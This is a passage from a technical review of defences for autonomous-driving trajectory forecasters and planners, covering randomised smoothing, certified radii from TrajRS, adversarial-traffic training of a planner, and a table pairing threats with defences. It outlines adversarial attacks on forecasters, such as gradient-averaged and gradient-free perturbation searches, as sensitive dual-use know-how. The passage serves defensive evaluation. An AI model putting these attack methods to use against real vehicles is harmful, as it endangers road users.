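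| Forecaster and data | Noise added to | No attack, before → after | Attack of up to 1 m, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | Positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| ADAPT, left turns | Controls | 1.17 → 1.16 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Positions | 0.12 → 0.34 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Controls, also in training | 0.12 → 0.38 | 6.34 → 1.10 |
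| ADAPT, roundabouts | Controls | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness, with at most a marginal loss of accuracy on normal data. Their results depend heavily on the choice of noise. On roundabouts, position noise nearly tripled ADAPT's error on normal data, from 0.54 to 1.50 metres, and control noise of 1 metre, without retraining, raised Trajectron++'s error under attack from 6.3 to 10.1 metres. Even the better settings tripled Trajectron++'s error on normal roundabout data, though the increase was only about 0.2 metres.

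The study describes no attack designed for the smoothed forecaster. ADAPT's result on left turns suggests that the attack was poorly matched to it, because the smoothed error fell from 1.56 to 1.43 metres when the attack's limit rose from 0.5 to 1 metre. The large gain on roundabouts also calls for caution. If much of Trajectron++'s error there comes from how the attack rebuilds the path, smoothing may have blurred that artefact rather than resisted an attack.

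An adaptive attack on a randomised defence averages the gradient over many samples of the noise:

$$\nabla_\delta \;\approx\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal L\big(y,f_\theta(x+\delta+\varepsilon_i)\big).$$

The attack then looks for a perturbation that works for most of the samples. A tester should add a gradient-free search, such as particle swarm optimisation or DTP-Attack by Li, Yan and colleagues. If that search causes more harm than PGD with the same limits, the defence is probably hiding the gradient rather than making the forecaster robust.

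### What a certified radius covers

TrajRS, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues published in June 2026, certifies how large a perturbation a pedestrian forecaster can tolerate. A tester first chooses a safety threshold, such as an average error of 2 metres. The method adds noise to the history many times and counts how often the forecasts stay within the threshold. From this count it calculates a cautious lower estimate $\underline p$ of the true share of safe outcomes. If $\underline p$ is above one half, the certified radius is

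$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p).$$

With $\sigma=0.3$ metres and 1,000 noisy histories, $\underline p$ is about 0.993 and the radius is about 0.74 metres if every history is safe. The number of samples therefore limits the radius, however robust the forecaster is. If only 900 histories are safe, the radius falls to about a third of a metre.

One version certifies the best of 20 forecasts. A stricter version asks for nearly all the forecasts to stay within the threshold. The table gives its radii in metres for one pedestrian in one scene:

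| Forecaster | Threshold 2 m | Threshold 3 m | Threshold 4 m | Threshold 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | None | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | None | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

A radius of 0.73 metres is practically the most that 1,000 samples can certify, so Trajectron++ and MID did about as well as this test allows. But the thresholds are large for a pedestrian, because an error of 2 metres can be the difference between waiting on the pavement and standing in the road.

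The radius limits the combined length of all the shifts, so an attacker who moves several positions can move each by less than the radius. If all eight past positions move equally, a radius of 0.73 metres allows 0.26 metres for each. The total also includes the neighbours' histories, so with four neighbours there are 40 positions, and equal shifts can be only 0.12 metres each. The certificate does not cover a track that jumps to another pedestrian 2 metres away.

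The proof guarantees that at least half of the noisy histories would still give safe forecasts after the attack. This isn't quite a guarantee for the single forecast that a planner would use. The calculation also needs the pedestrian's true future path, so it works in a test on recorded data but not while driving. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested only pedestrians. Cars make larger and faster movements, so they would need their own thresholds and noise levels.

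In the best-of-20 version, as the noise rose to 1 metre, Trajectron++'s error fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26 metres, but MemoNet's rose from 0.21 to 0.59. Each certificate in that test used 200,000 forecasts, 20 for each of 10,000 noisy histories.

### Training the planner against adversarial traffic

A planner also needs to respond well to dangers that are tracked and forecast correctly, such as a car that really cuts in. In *World Models as Adversaries* (July 2026), Nie, Mei and colleagues trained a planner for such cases. They started from Plan-R1, which plans by choosing one short movement after another and uses a similar model to predict the surrounding traffic.

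In the first stage, they kept the planner fixed and trained the traffic model to cause it trouble, using one or two nearby agents as attackers. To find out how much each attacker contributed, they replayed the scene with that agent driving normally. In the second stage, they fixed the traffic model and retrained the planner. The training gave extra weight to attacks in which the new planner did worse than the original:

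$$\text{regret}=U(\text{original planner})-U(\text{new planner}).$$

Here $U$ rewards progress and penalises collisions and other violations in the same attacked scene. Using the difference keeps training from concentrating on scenes where every planner would fail. Another penalty kept the planner close to its original behaviour in normal traffic.

On hard scenes from nuPlan with replayed traffic, the score rose from 77.45 to 80.05 out of 100. Results varied by about 0.4 points between training runs, so this gain is probably real. On ordinary scenes, the score hardly changed with replayed traffic and rose by 0.67 points when the traffic could react. The largest gain was 5.81 points, on a benchmark of rare interactions.

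The evidence for resistance to attack is weaker. When adversarial traffic replaced normal simulated traffic, the original planner lost 4.15 points and the retrained one lost 3.14. The retrained planner scored 2.82 points higher under attack, but it was already 1.81 points ahead in normal simulated traffic, where it also drove more cautiously. Its progress score there was 83.6, compared with 87.9 for the original planner, and its collision score was 93.4, compared with 89.2 (higher is better for both).

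Removing normal traffic from the training slightly raised the score on hard scenes, to 80.20, but lowered the score on ordinary scenes with reactive traffic from 90.71 to 88.60. A test that used only hard scenes would therefore have given the worse planner the higher score.

The adversary learned to exploit the original planner and then stayed fixed, so the test doesn't show how the retrained planner would handle traffic that had adapted to it. A tester should train a new adversary against the final planner. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover every scenario and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

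### Choosing a defence for a stated threat

Whether a defence is worthwhile often depends on how much it worsens performance on clean data. MA²T reduced UniAD's planning error under PGD by 0.71 metres but raised its error on clean data by 0.20 metres. At those values, the defence lowers average error only if attacks are present more than 22% of the time. Average error is a poor measure of safety, though, because an extra 0.20 metres may be harmless in normal driving while the attacked plan hits a parked car. Tests should therefore compare collisions and unnecessary hard braking with and without the defence, measured in closed loop.

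The right defence also depends on what the attacker can reach. These are reasonable starting points given the published results:

| Threat | Defence to try first | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver misleads the forecaster | Adversarial training on drivable paths | New attacks on the retrained model, lasting several forecasts |
| Small errors in tracked positions | Training on realistic tracking errors, or randomised smoothing | Steady drift as well as jitter |
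| Noise in camera images | Module-wise training | Attacks aimed at the plan, with many steps and restarts |
| False features from a cooperating car | Module-wise training that includes the shared features | Noise scaled to each feature's natural spread |
| A driver who really cuts in | Planner training against adversarial traffic | An adversary trained against the final planner |

None of these defences is a good answer to an intruder who controls the ego vehicle's software, so preventing the break-in matters more there.

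Smoothing and detection are easy to add, but they shouldn't be the only protection against an attacker who knows about them. Combining defences can also cause problems, since a forecaster trained on raw tracks may do worse on smoothed ones. Testers therefore have to measure the full combination, both on clean data and under an attack designed against all of it. It helps to decide before running the attacks how much worse the system may perform in normal driving, because a large gain under attack can make too great a loss seem acceptable afterwards.
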